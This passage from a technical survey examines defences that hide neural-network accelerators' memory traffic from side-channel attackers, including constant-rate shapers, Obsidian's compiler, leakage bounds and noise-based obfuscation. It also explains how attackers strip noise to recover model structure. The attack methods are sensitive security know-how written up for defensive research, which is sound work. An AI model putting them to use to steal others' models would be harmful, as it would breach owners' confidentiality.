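All this extra data must also go through the shaper. If the accelerator fetched a MAC outside the shaped channel for every real block, an observer could count the MACs and work out which blocks were real. MACs are also small and fit badly into fixed-size bursts, so the accelerator would have to fetch many together.

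The amount of data the checks add depends heavily on the scheme. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated thirteen neural networks on a server accelerator with 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth and on a smaller one with 10 GB/s. None of the simulations included a traffic shaper. The table gives the results for the server accelerator.

| Scheme | What it fetches from memory | Extra traffic | Slowdown |
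|---|---|---|---|
| SGX with 64-byte blocks | MACs, version numbers and hash tree | 30% | 22.0% |
| MGX with 64-byte blocks | MACs | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| SeDA | one combined MAC per layer | 0.12% | under 1% |

MGX doesn't store version numbers because a neural network's memory accesses are regular enough for the accelerator to compute the numbers itself. SeDA combines the MACs of all the blocks in a layer into one. Each block's MAC also depends on the block's position, so an attacker can't swap blocks without changing the combined MAC. The accelerator detects tampering slightly later than it would by checking each block separately.

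When memory requests are sent at a constant rate, the extra data from message authentication codes (MACs) adds almost no running time to a compute-bound layer, because it takes slots that fake requests would otherwise have filled. A memory-bound layer has no spare slots, so every extra byte adds to the running time.

In the two-layer example, MACs that add 12.5% to the data leave the first layer's time unchanged and lengthen the second's. The run goes from 20 milliseconds to 21.3 at 4 GB/s, and from 30 to 32.5 at 2 GB/s. If the security data adds 30%, the runs take 23 and 36 milliseconds. An unshaped accelerator could use spare memory bandwidth to carry some of the extra data, but a shaped one has to stay at its rate. An operator who raises the rate to recover the lost time adds fake traffic to the first layer. Integrity checks that add little data, such as SeDA's, are therefore especially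 useful alongside a shaper, although nobody seems to have measured the combination.

Encryption need not add much traffic, but the encryption engine must keep up with the shaper's full write rate, because fake writes must look encrypted too. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* lists an AES design that takes 11 clock cycles to process 16 bytes, or about 1.5 GB/s at 1 GHz. Three of these engines could handle 4 GB/s. A single engine of a faster design could too, but it takes up more than eight times the area of one slow engine.

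Sesame's tests may overstate the time that encryption takes, because they add a delay to every access to secret data. In the mode that Xuan and colleagues describe, the encryption engine prepares random-looking bits while the data is on its way, then combines them with the data in one quick step. This would hide most of the delay, so shaping would account for a larger share of the remaining overhead.

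Some accelerators do not yet have this extra traffic. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 leaves the memory attached to the GPU unencrypted even in confidential mode. It reports that the newer B100 encrypts this memory, but *CloakLM* (2026) says both generations rely on access control alone because encryption would slow every memory access too much. Even if the B100 does encrypt its memory, the shaped channel would carry much more data only if the GPU also stored integrity hashes or version numbers in that memory.

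## How can the bandwidth cost be reduced?

A constant-rate shaper can't give the slots it fills with fake requests to another tenant, because that tenant would speed up whenever the protected program made fewer requests and could detect the change. Only the protected program can safely use them. Its owner can change it to request data at a steadier rate, or to load data early in slots that would otherwise carry fake requests. The operator can save energy by not carrying out the fake requests, provided no attacker can observe the memory itself, or save bandwidth by letting the rate change a few times, which leaks a small amount of information.

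*Obsidian*, a design tool built by Banerjee and colleagues in 2024, makes better use of a program's own slots by changing how the network runs, without changing the shaper. It is for accelerators that have a Sesame-style shaper, an encryption and integrity unit, and hardware for wiping scratchpads. Obsidian uses quick formulas to search a huge number of ways to run a network, then simulates the best 40 in detail.

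### Choosing tiles, hashes and a rate

The search covers the order of each layer's calculations as well as its tile sizes. A convolution has seven nested loops, which run over the filters, the filters' height and width, the pictures, the pictures' height and width, and the channels. These loops can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 orders, and combining those with different tile sizes gives hundreds of thousands of options per layer. The best options reuse data while it is still in the scratchpad, which reduces memory traffic. Obsidian searches for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best options so far. It discards any that are more than 10% worse than the best, and keeps between 2 and 16 for each layer.

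Obsidian then chooses how much data each integrity hash should cover, from 64 bytes to 4 KB. Larger blocks need fewer hashes, but the accelerator has to load a whole block to check any part of it. Suppose a tile needs 1 KB of consecutive data and each hash takes up 8 bytes. With 64-byte blocks, the accelerator loads 16 hashes along with the data, for a total of 1,152 bytes. With a 1 KB block that lines up with the tile, it loads 1,032 bytes, and with a 4 KB block it loads 4,104. A later tile may need the extra data, and Obsidian counts that data as useful if the tile comes soon enough for it to still be in the scratchpad.

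The next step is to calculate the shaping rate that each option needs. Let *D* be the data the layer uses, *X* the extra data it loads only to check hashes, and *H* the hashes themselves, all in bytes. *T* is the layer's running time, and *K* is the rate at which the encryption unit can process data. A memory-bound layer needs a shaping rate of

*B* = *K* + (*X* + *H*)/*T*,

and a compute-bound layer needs

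*B* = (*D* + *X* + *H*)/*T*.

In a memory-bound layer, the encryption unit is the bottleneck, so the shaper has to deliver useful data as fast as the unit can process it, in addition to the security data. A compute-bound layer can receive its data more slowly, as long as everything arrives by the time the arithmetic finishes. The first equation may be slightly optimistic, because checking the security data could use some of the unit's capacity.

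In the two-layer example, each layer needs 10 milliseconds of arithmetic, and the first loads 10 MB while the second loads 40 MB. If hashes add 12.5% to the data, loading it during the arithmetic takes 1.125 GB/s for the first layer and 4.5 GB/s for the second. The second rate would exceed the limit of an encryption unit that handles 4 GB/s.

#### One rate for the whole model

Giving each layer its own rate would avoid most of the fake traffic, but an observer would see the rate change at the boundary between layers. A low rate would also reveal that a layer is compute-bound. Obsidian therefore uses one rate for the whole run. For each combination of options, it starts with the highest rate that any layer needs and lowers it in fixed steps. It calculates the energy-delay product (energy used multiplied by running time) at each step and keeps the rate with the lowest product.

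This measure gives a lot of weight to speed. Leaving out the hashes and counting only the energy for moving data, the product for the two-layer example at rates up to 4 GB/s is proportional to

(10 + 40/*B*)² × *B* = 100*B* + 800 + 1,600/*B*.

The product is lowest at 4 GB/s and rises above that rate because the run gets no faster. Obsidian actually adds up a separate product for each layer, which removes the 800 but leaves the minimum in the same place. The search would therefore select 4 GB/s, although 37.5% of the traffic would be fake. Including the energy of the rest of the machine would favour speed even more. The search also leaves out total throughput, which can favour a lower rate when tenants compete for bandwidth.

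#### Simulated annealing

Because all the layers share a rate, Obsidian can't choose the best option for each one separately. An option that makes one layer slightly faster may require a higher rate, which adds fake traffic to the others. Trying every combination would take too long, since even two options for each of 50 layers give about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations.

Obsidian instead uses simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. It starts with a random option for each layer, makes a random change, and recalculates the energy-delay product. It always accepts a change that lowers the product. If the product rises, it accepts the change with probability

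*e*<sup>(old product − new product)/*t*</sup>,

where the "temperature" *t* starts high and gradually falls. For example, Obsidian accepts a change that raises the product by 1 about 61% of the time when *t* is 2, but less than 1% of the time when *t* is 0.2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape combinations that no single change can improve. For instance, two layers might both need new tiles before the shared rate can fall. Obsidian runs the search from 40 starting points, with 1,000 steps each, and passes the 40 results to the next stage. In tests, annealing gave an energy-delay product up to 20% lower than taking each layer's best option.

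### Loading data early

Even with well-chosen tiles, some layers leave slots empty while others wait for data. Obsidian's second stage moves loads from later layers into the empty slots of earlier ones.

Suppose the shaper in the two-layer example runs at 2.5 GB/s. It sends 25 MB during the first layer's 10 milliseconds of arithmetic, but that layer needs only 10 MB. The accelerator can use the remaining slots to load 15 MB of the second layer's data. The other 25 MB then arrives during the second layer's own 10 milliseconds. The run takes 20 milliseconds and needs no fake traffic. Without early loading, it would take 26 milliseconds and include 15 MB of fake traffic. An observer sees a steady 2.5 GB/s either way.

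The main limit is scratchpad space, because the early data has to wait there until the second layer starts. The table shows the lowest rate that still lets the run finish in 20 milliseconds, depending on how much of the scratchpad is free.

| Free scratchpad space | Shaping rate | Total traffic | Fake traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 GB/s | 80 MB | 30 MB |
| 3 MB | 3.7 GB/s | 74 MB | 24 MB |
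| 6 MB | 3.4 GB/s | 68 MB | 18 MB |
| 15 MB | 2.5 GB/s | 50 MB | 0 MB |

Each free megabyte of scratchpad removes 2 MB of fake traffic. Eliminating fake traffic in this example would take 15 MB, but the larger accelerator that Banerjee and colleagues simulated has only about 14 MB of scratchpad, including 6 MB for weights.

Obsidian's compiler works out when the arithmetic unit will next use each piece of data. If the next use is too far off for the data to stay in the scratchpad, the compiler marks the data's space as free. It then moves later loads forward to fill that space, starting with the data the network will use soonest. The shaper queues these loads and sends them in place of fake requests.

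The compiler also has to check that the data exists. Weights don't change during a run, so the accelerator can load them at any time. A layer's input is usually the output of an earlier layer, so the accelerator can't load it until that layer has produced it. When a layer needs a result immediately, Obsidian copies it straight from the output scratchpad to the input scratchpad. This avoids encrypting the result, writing it to memory and reading it back. The shaper fills the freed slots with other requests, so an observer can't tell that the transfers are missing.

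Early loading helps only when a layer with spare slots comes before one that needs them. If the example's layers ran in the opposite order, the run at 2.5 GB/s would still take 26 milliseconds, because the spare slots would come too late. They could help only if another run followed immediately and had data to load.

The bandwidth savings also depend on how often tenants swap. Banerjee and colleagues turn early loading off when tenants swap after every layer, because the next layer to run belongs to another tenant. Obsidian instead wipes secret data from the freed scratchpad space during the layer, so that less remains to wipe at the swap. This early wiping covered 22.8% of the data on the cloud accelerator and 11.2% on the edge device. To get the bandwidth savings, a provider would therefore have to give each tenant turns that last several layers.

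#### Why compilers do this better than processors

In 2015, before Obsidian, Shafiee and colleagues tried putting spare slots to use on ordinary processors. Their scheme, Fixed Service, used a prefetcher, which predicts the data a program will need next. When a program had no request ready for its slot, Fixed Service requested some of the predicted data instead of sending a fake request. A wrong prediction took no extra bandwidth, because the slot would otherwise have carried a fake request.

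Only 43.7% of these prefetches fetched useful data, but programs ran 11% faster on average. Prefetching also made an unprotected system 6.3% faster, so less than half of that 11% may come from using the spare slots. An accelerator's compiler can usually determine in advance which data will be needed, so it should be able to fill more of the slots with useful fetches, as long as the scratchpad has room.

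### How much Obsidian saves

Banerjee and colleagues tested Obsidian in simulation on seven networks, including image classifiers, a recommendation system, a Go-playing network and a small Transformer (the type of network used in today's language models). They simulated a cloud accelerator similar to Google's first TPU and a much smaller edge device, which would run a model close to its user. The table gives average reductions compared with a protected accelerator without Obsidian.

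| Reduction | Cloud | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, first stage | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Running time, second stage | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Running time, reported total | 29.6% | 20.6% |
| Energy, first stage | 24% | 19% or 8.4% |
| Energy, second stage | 13.8% | 13.1% |
| Energy, reported total | 37.8% | 21.5% |

The totals are the sums of the two stages' percentages. From the wording, though, the second-stage percentages seem to be savings on what was left after the first stage. If so, running time falls by 27.7% for the cloud and 19.6% for the edge, and cloud energy use falls by 34.5%.

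The edge energy figure is less certain. Banerjee and colleagues give the first-stage saving as 19% in their abstract and 8.4% in their evaluation. The reported total of 21.5% uses the lower figure, but 8.4% is also the reduction in running time, so the lower energy figure may be a copying error.

#### A weak baseline

The first-stage savings probably reflect better tiling more than better shaping, because Banerjee and colleagues compared Obsidian with an accelerator whose tiles they had hardly tuned. For this baseline, they ran the genetic algorithm for only one generation, used 64-byte hash blocks throughout, and left the shaping rate to the user. An owner who already uses a good compiler would gain less from Obsidian.

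Some of the intermediate results support this. Better tiles and loop orders alone reduced the running time of the slowest layers by 22.5% in the cloud and 26.2% on the edge. After Obsidian also chose the hash blocks, memory traffic was 29.1% lower in the cloud. Fewer hashes can't account for all of that reduction, because with 64-byte blocks, hashes make up about 11% of the traffic if each takes 8 bytes, and 20% if each takes 16. The rest must have come largely from tilings that reuse more data, which would speed up an unshaped accelerator too.

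The second-stage reductions of 9.1% and 12.2% are better evidence of what an owner can gain by using a shaper's spare slots, but even they include the benefit of copying results between scratchpads, which doesn't require a shaper. The compiler replaced more than 20% of the fake requests for ResNet-50 and for an object detector with similarly small layers. The share was especially high for the recommendation system, whose layers do a lot of arithmetic, and low for AlexNet, because its large layers fill the scratchpad.

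The cloud accelerator's design may have limited the second stage. It has 65,536 arithmetic units running at 800 MHz, but its encryption unit handles only 6.4 GB/s, or 1.6 billion 32-bit numbers a second. If each arithmetic unit can do one multiplication per cycle, a layer becomes compute-bound only when it does about 33,000 multiplications for every number it loads. On the edge device, the threshold is 512. A typical convolution in ResNet-50 does a few hundred multiplications per number loaded when processing a single picture, so most layers in the cloud simulation should have been memory-bound, with few spare slots, unless many of the arithmetic units sat idle. Banerjee and colleagues instead attribute the edge device's larger gain to its tighter resources, which create more bottlenecks to remove.

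All these percentages measure improvement over a slow protected accelerator, so they don't give the overhead that remains compared with an unprotected one. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test Obsidian against an attack. Sesame's security results should mostly carry over to Obsidian, because the shaper still sends requests at a constant rate. The simulated memory also closes each row after use, which removes one source of timing differences, but the order in which requests reach the memory banks could still depend on the model.

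#### Smaller hashes

Obsidian seems to have had no direct successor by late 2026, but newer integrity schemes, such as SeDA from Xuan and colleagues, nearly eliminate *H*, the hash term in Obsidian's equations.

Switching to SeDA could save a shaped accelerator more traffic than the hashes themselves take up. In the two-layer example, hashes that add 12.5% to the real traffic raise the rate needed for a 20-millisecond run from 4 to 4.5 GB/s, so the shaper sends 90 MB instead of 80 MB. Of the extra 10 MB, 6.25 MB is hashes and 3.75 MB is additional fake traffic during the first layer. SeDA would remove nearly all of it. It would also make Obsidian's choice of hash block less important, but not its choice of tiles and rate.

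### Skipping fake requests in the memory controller

The memory controller can save energy by skipping the DRAM access for a fake request while still reserving its time, as in DAGguise (Deutsch et al.). This saves no bandwidth, because other users can't use the reserved time.

Skipping the fake requests also removes the protection against anyone who can observe the memory bus. In the two-layer example at 4 GB/s, real requests fill a quarter of the slots in the first layer and all of them in the second. If the controller skips the fake requests, bus traffic jumps from 1 to 4 GB/s after 10 milliseconds, exactly as it would without a shaper.

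When the memory controller skips fake requests, a cloud operator still sees them in a traffic counter between the shaper and the controller, but not in one at the DRAM. When the controller carries out every fake request, each tenant's memory uses a constant amount of power, which Shafiee and colleagues count as an advantage. They recommend skipping fake requests only if nobody is likely to attack the machine by measuring its energy use.

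Obsidian is meant to withstand an attacker who can see how busy the bus is, so its shaper cannot drop any fake requests. Replacing them with useful loads is safe against such an attacker, since every slot still carries a request.

Skipping requests might also leak information to a co-tenant on newer memory that counts how often each row is opened. A real request adds to a row's count but a skipped one doesn't, so the number of protective pauses could depend on how many requests were real. *When Mitigations Backfire* explains that such a pause stops the entire memory channel. So a co-tenant could notice it even without sharing any banks with the victim.

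### What the shaping rate reveals

A rate tuned to a model reveals something about that model, but a provider can limit the leak by restricting the number of rates available. If it allows 16 rates, an observer learns at most log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits from the rate chosen.

How much those 4 bits matter depends on what the attacker already knows. If a thousand equally likely models are spread evenly over the 16 rates, measuring the rate leaves about 60 candidates. If the attacker only wants to know which of 16 published models is running, 4 bits could be enough to identify it. Some models can also leak more than others. If only one model uses the highest rate, an attacker who sees that rate has identified the model, however many others share the remaining rates.

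Offering fewer rates reveals less but wastes more bandwidth, because each model has to round the rate it needs up to an allowed one. Suppose the allowed rates run from 0.25 to 8 GB/s, each larger than the last by the same ratio. With 16 rates, rounding up adds at most 26%. With four, the leak falls to 2 bits, but rounding up can more than triple the rate. Without early loading, the example network needs 4 GB/s, which is one of the 16 rates. With four rates, it would have to run at 8 GB/s, and its share of fake traffic would rise from 37.5% to 68.8%.

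An unrestricted search could reveal much more. If trusted software accepted any rate up to 4 GB/s in steps of 1 MB/s, the choice of rate could reveal about 12 bits. Providers could avoid this by publishing a short list of rates for Obsidian to choose from.

They could also make sure that many models share each rate. According to *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), a web-browsing defence called Palette gives websites with similar traffic a common pattern. Models with similar bandwidth needs could likewise share a rate with little waste.

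### Changing the rate during a run

A single rate suits a program poorly if the program's bandwidth needs change over time. DAGguise adjusts its rate during a run, but only in response to competition for memory, so the changes reveal nothing about the victim. Adjusting the rate to the victim's needs leaks information, though a designer can limit how much.

Fletcher, Ren and colleagues, in *Suppressing the Oblivious RAM Timing Channel* (2014), showed how to reduce the bandwidth overhead for a processor that uses oblivious RAM (ORAM) to hide its addresses. Fake requests used especially large amounts of bandwidth on this processor, because each ORAM access moved 24.2 KB to fetch 64 bytes of data. Their design divides the run into epochs, whose lengths don't depend on the secret, and keeps the request rate constant within each epoch. At the end of each one, the hardware picks the most suitable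 rate from a short public list, based on how many real requests the program made and how long they waited.

With *r* rates and *n* epochs, there are *r*<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences of rates. An observer therefore learns at most

*n* × log<sub>2</sub> *r* bits.

With four rates and 16 epochs, the limit is 16 × 2 = 32 bits. The limit holds for any program, including one written to leak secrets, and for any method of choosing the rates, because it depends only on the number of sequences an observer could see.

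Fletcher and colleagues kept the number of epochs small by making each one four times as long as the one before. The first lasted about a second, so 16 epochs would cover a run of roughly 150 years. Most programs would finish after only a few rate changes.

In simulations, the 32-bit version ran 20% slower than ORAM without timing protection and used 12% more power. Compared with the 32-bit version, a constant rate that gave the same speed used 34% more power, and a constant rate that used the same power was 30% slower. A 16-bit version was only 5% slower than the 32-bit one and used 3% less power, so much of the benefit came from a few rate changes. For example, one video-encoding program was compute-bound for a long time and then became memory-bound. It would have run 2.88 times slower if the hardware hadn't switched to a faster rate.

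#### What the limit leaves out

The 32 bits cover only the choice of rates. The program's end time can reveal up to 62 more, for a total of 94. Rounding the end time up to the next multiple of about a second cuts the 62 bits to 32. Because leaks from separate channels add up, a provider that offers 16 shaping rates and up to 20 possible run lengths should allow for about 8.3 bits in all.

A limit in bits also doesn't rule out a rare but serious leak. Suppose a program uses a fast rate only when three secret bits match a particular pattern. There are two possible traces, so the limit is 1 bit, but an observer who sees the fast rate learns all three bits. If the secret bits are random, this happens in one run out of eight.

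*Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* describes a network shaper, NetShaper, that instead limits leakage through differential privacy. Differential privacy restricts how much more likely any observation can be under one secret than under a similar one, with a small allowance for exceptions. It therefore gives more protection against rare traces that identify a secret, but the designer must decide which secrets count as similar.

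Repeated runs are a more immediate problem for machine learning. If each run can leak 32 bits, *N* runs can leak up to 32*N*. The same computation can produce different rates each time, because the hardware chooses rates based on delays that other tenants' traffic changes. An attacker could create such traffic deliberately. Fletcher and colleagues prevent repeated runs by making the processor erase the encryption key when the user's session ends, so nobody can process the same data again. This would work poorly for a model that has to answer thousands of requests.

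#### Applying the method to neural networks

Fletcher and colleagues say that their scheme can work without ORAM if fake requests look the same as real ones, so in principle it could set the rate of a shaper like Sesame's. In the two-layer example, a shaper could send 1 GB/s for the first 10 milliseconds and 4 GB/s for the next 10. The run would take 20 milliseconds, with no fake traffic and no data waiting in the scratchpad. With two possible rates and two epochs, the leak would be at most 2 bits.

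The example works so well only because the layer boundary falls at the end of an epoch. A shaper that changed its rate at every layer boundary, even in the middle of an epoch, would leak more than the formula's bound, because the timing of the changes would also reveal information.

Even with fixed epochs, frequent rate changes could reveal a lot. In the earlier tests, ResNet-50 has 52 layer boundaries, and so 53 layers. With one epoch per layer and four possible rates, the changes could leak up to 106 bits, or two per layer. Identifying one network structure among 10<sup>35</sup> takes about 116 bits, so a limit of 106 offers little protection for an architecture.

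A provider that wanted to change the rate during a run would be safer making a few changes at standard times, with the compiler choosing the rates in advance. Every run of the model would then follow the same sequence of rates whatever the other tenants did, so an attacker would learn nothing more about the model by observing further runs.

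## Would random noise or partial obfuscation do the job more cheaply?

Even a well-tuned shaper needs special hardware and usually takes some bandwidth from other tenants. Several groups have instead tried altering the traffic just enough for an attacker to misread it. The altered traffic still depends on the model, so these methods don't provide indistinguishability. Whether they are good enough depends on how much the attacker knows about them and how often the attacker can observe the same model running.

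### Disguising a network in software

The methods with the least overhead change only the network, not the hardware. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that rewrites a network so that it gives the same answers but leaves a different trace. The tool can split a layer in two and join the results, or insert a layer that either passes its input on unchanged or contains only zeros and has no effect on the output. It can also widen a layer by duplicating channels, pad its filters with zeros, or add zeros to its results. Finally, it can stop the compiler from merging small operations or steer it towards slightly slower tile sizes.

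An ordinary compiler doesn't vary the trace by itself. Li and colleagues ran the automatic tuner of TVM, a deep-learning compiler, with 200, 400 and 800 trials on the same layer, and it chose the same arrangement each time.

Changing the sequence of layers adds between 14% and 130% to the running time of each affected layer. The tool therefore uses a genetic algorithm to find the few changes that confuse an attacker most within a time limit. On ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, changes that made the network 2% slower left the attacker's predicted layer sequence 44 edits away from the true one. In another test, the attacker estimated that a layer with 64 input and 128 output channels had 207 and 93.

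These results are striking for a 2% slowdown, but the attackers had trained only on ordinary networks. The tool also seems to have used the same attackers both to choose its changes and to score them.

*NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) tests a better-informed attacker who has a copy of the obfuscation tool. The attacker uses it to disguise many random networks, records their traces, and trains a model of the kind used to translate human languages to turn a disguised layer sequence back into the original. To resist this attack, the paper proposes ReDLock, which switches changes on or off at random for each layer. *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) describes a later design that looks for changes that make all the layers' traces resemble each other.

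The table gives the attacker's error in edits per layer, as for DeepSniffer. Ahmadi and colleagues consider an error near or above 1 safe.

| Method | Running time, relative to the original | Error of an ordinary attack | Error after NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 1.37 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| ReDLock | 2 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| DNN-Alias | 1.4 | 2 | 1.1 |

NeuroUnlock undid about two thirds of NeurObfuscator's effect. ReDLock held up better but doubled the running time, and its error of 0.60 still falls short of its designers' own standard. DNN-Alias is the only one of these methods to meet that standard, and it comes closest to shaping because it tries to remove the differences between layers. Its 40% slowdown is well above the 14.6% average that Banerjee and colleagues measured for their shaper, although the hardware and the attacks were too different for a strict comparison. The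 main advantage of these methods is that a tenant can use them on an existing GPU without the provider's help.

### Hiding selected clues in hardware

A disguised network computes the same function as the original, so an attacker could steal the disguised version instead. Che and Wang raise this objection to NeurObfuscator in *DNNCloak*. The objection may matter less than it seems, because an attacker who recovers only the structure still has to train the network. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained a disguised network from scratch to sort images into ten classes, its accuracy stayed near 10%, no better than guessing.

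DNNCloak, from 2022, changes the accelerator instead. It is meant for an attacker who probes the memory bus and reads the addresses, and it tries to hide only the clues that known attacks use:

- It splits each layer into smaller ones. Each part also reads the output of the part before, which it doesn't need, so the attacker sees a false layer boundary.
- It keeps a random share of each layer's output on the chip, so that the output looks smaller than it is.
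- It adds dummy accesses to pooling layers, which shrink an image between convolutions. These layers made about 32 memory accesses per millisecond, against 95 for convolutions.
- It scrambles addresses, so that the attacker can't tell one layer's weights from the next by their location.

Splitting AlexNet's layers into an average of 32 parts raised the number of structures that fit the trace from 24 to about 10<sup>13</sup>. The added accesses and splitting increased the time spent on memory by 26%. Che and Wang report an overall time 14% lower than an unprotected accelerator's, but only because DNNCloak also sets 40% of the weights to zero and stores the rest more compactly. An owner could remove those weights without hiding anything, so 26% is the better estimate of how much memory time the protection adds.

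### Delays that mislead a classifier

Another way to save time is to train the defence against the attacker. *Defensive ML* (Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2023) puts a small neural network in the memory controller to set the delay on each response. The network takes the 32 most recent response times as input and has an internal memory for longer patterns. It can only add delay, since memory can't respond before the data is ready. The controller can't distinguish the attacker's requests from other users', so it delays responses to everyone.

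During training, a classifier learns to infer the secret from the delayed responses, and it keeps learning as the defence changes. A second network measures how far apart the responses for different secrets are. The defence learns to defeat both while keeping its average delay within a set limit. Nam and colleagues then compress it to fit in the memory controller. They estimate that the final version would need at most 0.74 watts and 0.69 square millimetres on a modern chip.

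The victims were two cryptographic programs, RSA and EdDSA, on a desktop processor. The attacker timed its own memory reads and tried to guess one secret bit from each pass through the victim's main loop. After finalising the defence, the researchers trained seven new classifiers on traces collected with it running, which is the right test for an adaptive attacker. The best classifier was correct 53.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

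The trained defence added 43 processor cycles to the average read for RSA. Padding every read to the same constant time hid the bit completely, but it took 88 cycles. In simulations, the trained defence slowed programs that use memory heavily by 8%, and constant padding slowed them by 17%. Random delays leaked 12 times as many bits per measurement as the trained ones.

An attacker who guesses a bit with 53.2% accuracy learns almost nothing from one observation, but can learn much more if the victim uses the same secret repeatedly. If the attacker's errors are independent across observations, a majority vote over about 660 observations of the same bit would be correct 95% of the time. With constant padding, the vote would still be correct only half the time.

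The results also seem unlikely to carry over to neural networks. In the RSA test, the defence had to disguise a difference that affected 42 reads. In the earlier VTA example, loading a tile takes 1.3 milliseconds, long enough for an attacker to time thousands of reads, all slowed by the same load. The defence adds no fake requests, so an operator's traffic counter would still record every tile. It also needs training for each kind of victim, since a version trained on EdDSA let an attacker guess RSA bits with 66.1% accuracy.

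### How an attacker removes noise

Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, make a more general case against adding noise to a network's traffic. Let *X* be the true volume of data that a layer moves, and *N* the volume that the defence adds. The attacker observes

*Y* = *X* + *N*.

*X* is the same in every run because the network doesn't change. The attacker can use this to recover *X* in three ways, which work best together.

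#### Averaging over runs

If the attacker records many runs, the average of *Y* approaches *X* plus the average of *N*. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so noise with a standard deviation of 10,000 bytes leaves an error of about 100 bytes after 10,000 runs. If the noise averages zero, the average of *Y* is therefore a close estimate of *X*. If the defence only adds traffic, the attacker can use the smallest observed value as the estimate instead.

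An attacker can remove some dummy traffic without averaging. *Neural ORAM* describes an early defence with very low memory overhead, which shuffles addresses and adds dummy accesses. Shrivastava and Sarangi show how an attacker can filter these out in a small version of VGG-16. The first layer makes 1,568 real writes and 784 dummy ones, but the next layer never reads the dummy data. Shuffling doesn't hide this, because a write and its later read still use the same address.

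#### Leaked constants

A designer can choose noise with an average well above zero. In one of Shrivastava and Sarangi's examples, the defence adds 22,400 on average to the volume of VGG-16's first layer. The layer's input is a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, so its true volume is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. After many runs, the attacker's average settles at

150,528 + 22,400 = 172,928.

The attacker can't tell from this number alone how much is noise. But if the designer has built the 22,400 into every chip, one dishonest employee can reveal it, and the attacker can then subtract it to get the exact answer. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, a design should stay secure even when everything except the key is public.

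In this example the attacker may not need an insider. Anyone who sends pictures to the model probably knows their size, and can subtract 150,528 from the average to find the constant. If the defence uses the same constant for every layer, this exposes the other layers too.

#### Knowledge of typical networks

Most layer sizes are a large square multiplied by a smaller number, because networks usually process square images in several channels. The true volume above is 224² × 3. The noisy volume, 172,928, has no square factor larger than 8², and 8² × 2,702 is an implausible shape for the first layer of an image classifier. An attacker who suspected that the noise was constant could therefore try different values for it and keep those that gave plausible shapes.

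Shrivastava and Sarangi also use outside knowledge against DNNCloak. To create false layer boundaries, DNNCloak must write some data back unchanged. Real networks rarely do this, so an attacker who sees that the stored values stay the same can ignore those writes. This should work only if encrypting the same value twice gives the same result. Che and Wang describe an encryption method that uses a fresh random-looking pad for every write, which would make unchanged data look new.

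#### How many runs it takes

With these methods, Shrivastava and Sarangi report breaking all six defences they examined, including NeurObfuscator and DNNCloak, in at most 60,000 runs. They estimate that this would take 8 to 10 hours on real chips.

Noise can still be worthwhile when the signal is weak and measurements are hard to obtain. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) simulates attacks that recover a network's weights from power consumption. Even low noise raised the number of power traces needed about a hundredfold. At one noise level 200,000 traces were enough, at twice that level the attack needed 400,000, and at four times that level even 800,000 were too few. Noise would probably protect memory traffic less well, because a layer's traffic volume is a much stronger signal than the power used by one multiplication, and a popular online model may run 60,000 times in an hour.

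### Scaling the traffic as well

NeuroPlug, the defence that Shrivastava and Sarangi propose, compresses the data before adding noise. The attacker then observes

*Y* = *CX* + *N*,

where *C* is the compressed size as a fraction of the original. The accelerator packs compressed tiles into bins of 60 KB and leaves a random part of each bin empty. It always reads or writes whole bins and takes the same time over each one. The settings for the noise are part of the encrypted model's key, so a chip designer has no constant to leak, and the owner can change them.

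Averaging can remove the noise, *N*, but not the compression factor, *C*. Suppose the attacker has removed all the noise and is left with 60,000 bytes. Shrivastava and Sarangi assume data may shrink by a factor of 1.5 to 40, so the true volume could be between 90,000 and 2.4 million bytes. The attacker can't work out the factor by sending similar pictures repeatedly, because the factor either stays the same or changes unpredictably. The first layers are the exception, because the attacker knows the picture. NeuroPlug therefore mixes dummy data into them before compression.

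To measure the protection, the researchers rank an attacker's guesses for each layer from most to least likely, find the position of the true size, and multiply these positions across the layers. For VGG-16 this gives about 10<sup>70</sup> possibilities, compared with 10<sup>26</sup> for the same noise without compression. For ResNet-18 the figure is 10<sup>196</sup>.

Such large numbers probably overstate the security. An attacker who wants a working copy doesn't need every layer's exact size, and many of the 10<sup>70</sup> candidates must be close enough to the original to train well. In a more direct test, the nine best networks that an attacker could guess reached only 10% to 20% accuracy on a ten-way image task. But the traces still carried some information. Mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, was 0.436 between NeuroPlug's memory traffic and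 the secret, against 0.846 for DNNCloak. It was 0.234 for purely random traffic, which a perfect shaper would match.

In simulation, DNNCloak was 15.48% slower than NeuroPlug. Most of NeuroPlug's advantage seems to come from compression, which on its own made an unprotected accelerator 2.52 times faster. NeuroPlug loses part of this gain by adding dummy data, and DNNCloak compresses only the weights. An owner could use the compression without the protection, as with DNNCloak's pruning.

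### Does the criticism apply to shaping?

Shrivastava and Sarangi write that all published defences add noise to the signal, but this overlooks constant-rate shapers such as Sesame. A constant-rate shaper replaces the signal. If it sends *B* bytes a second for *T* seconds, the attacker observes

*Y* = *B* × *T*,

and the layer's true volume doesn't appear in the equation. Averaging a million runs gives the same flat line as a single run. An insider can reveal *B*, but anyone who measures the traffic already knows it. NeuroPlug relies on the same principle when it gives every bin the same size and the same processing time.

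If *T* depends on the model, an attacker can still use knowledge of typical networks, so the shaper still has to run until a standard time. Averaging over many runs could also expose small flaws in a real shaper. Sesame's security test used fifty runs per network, while NeuroPlug's attacker may use 60,000.

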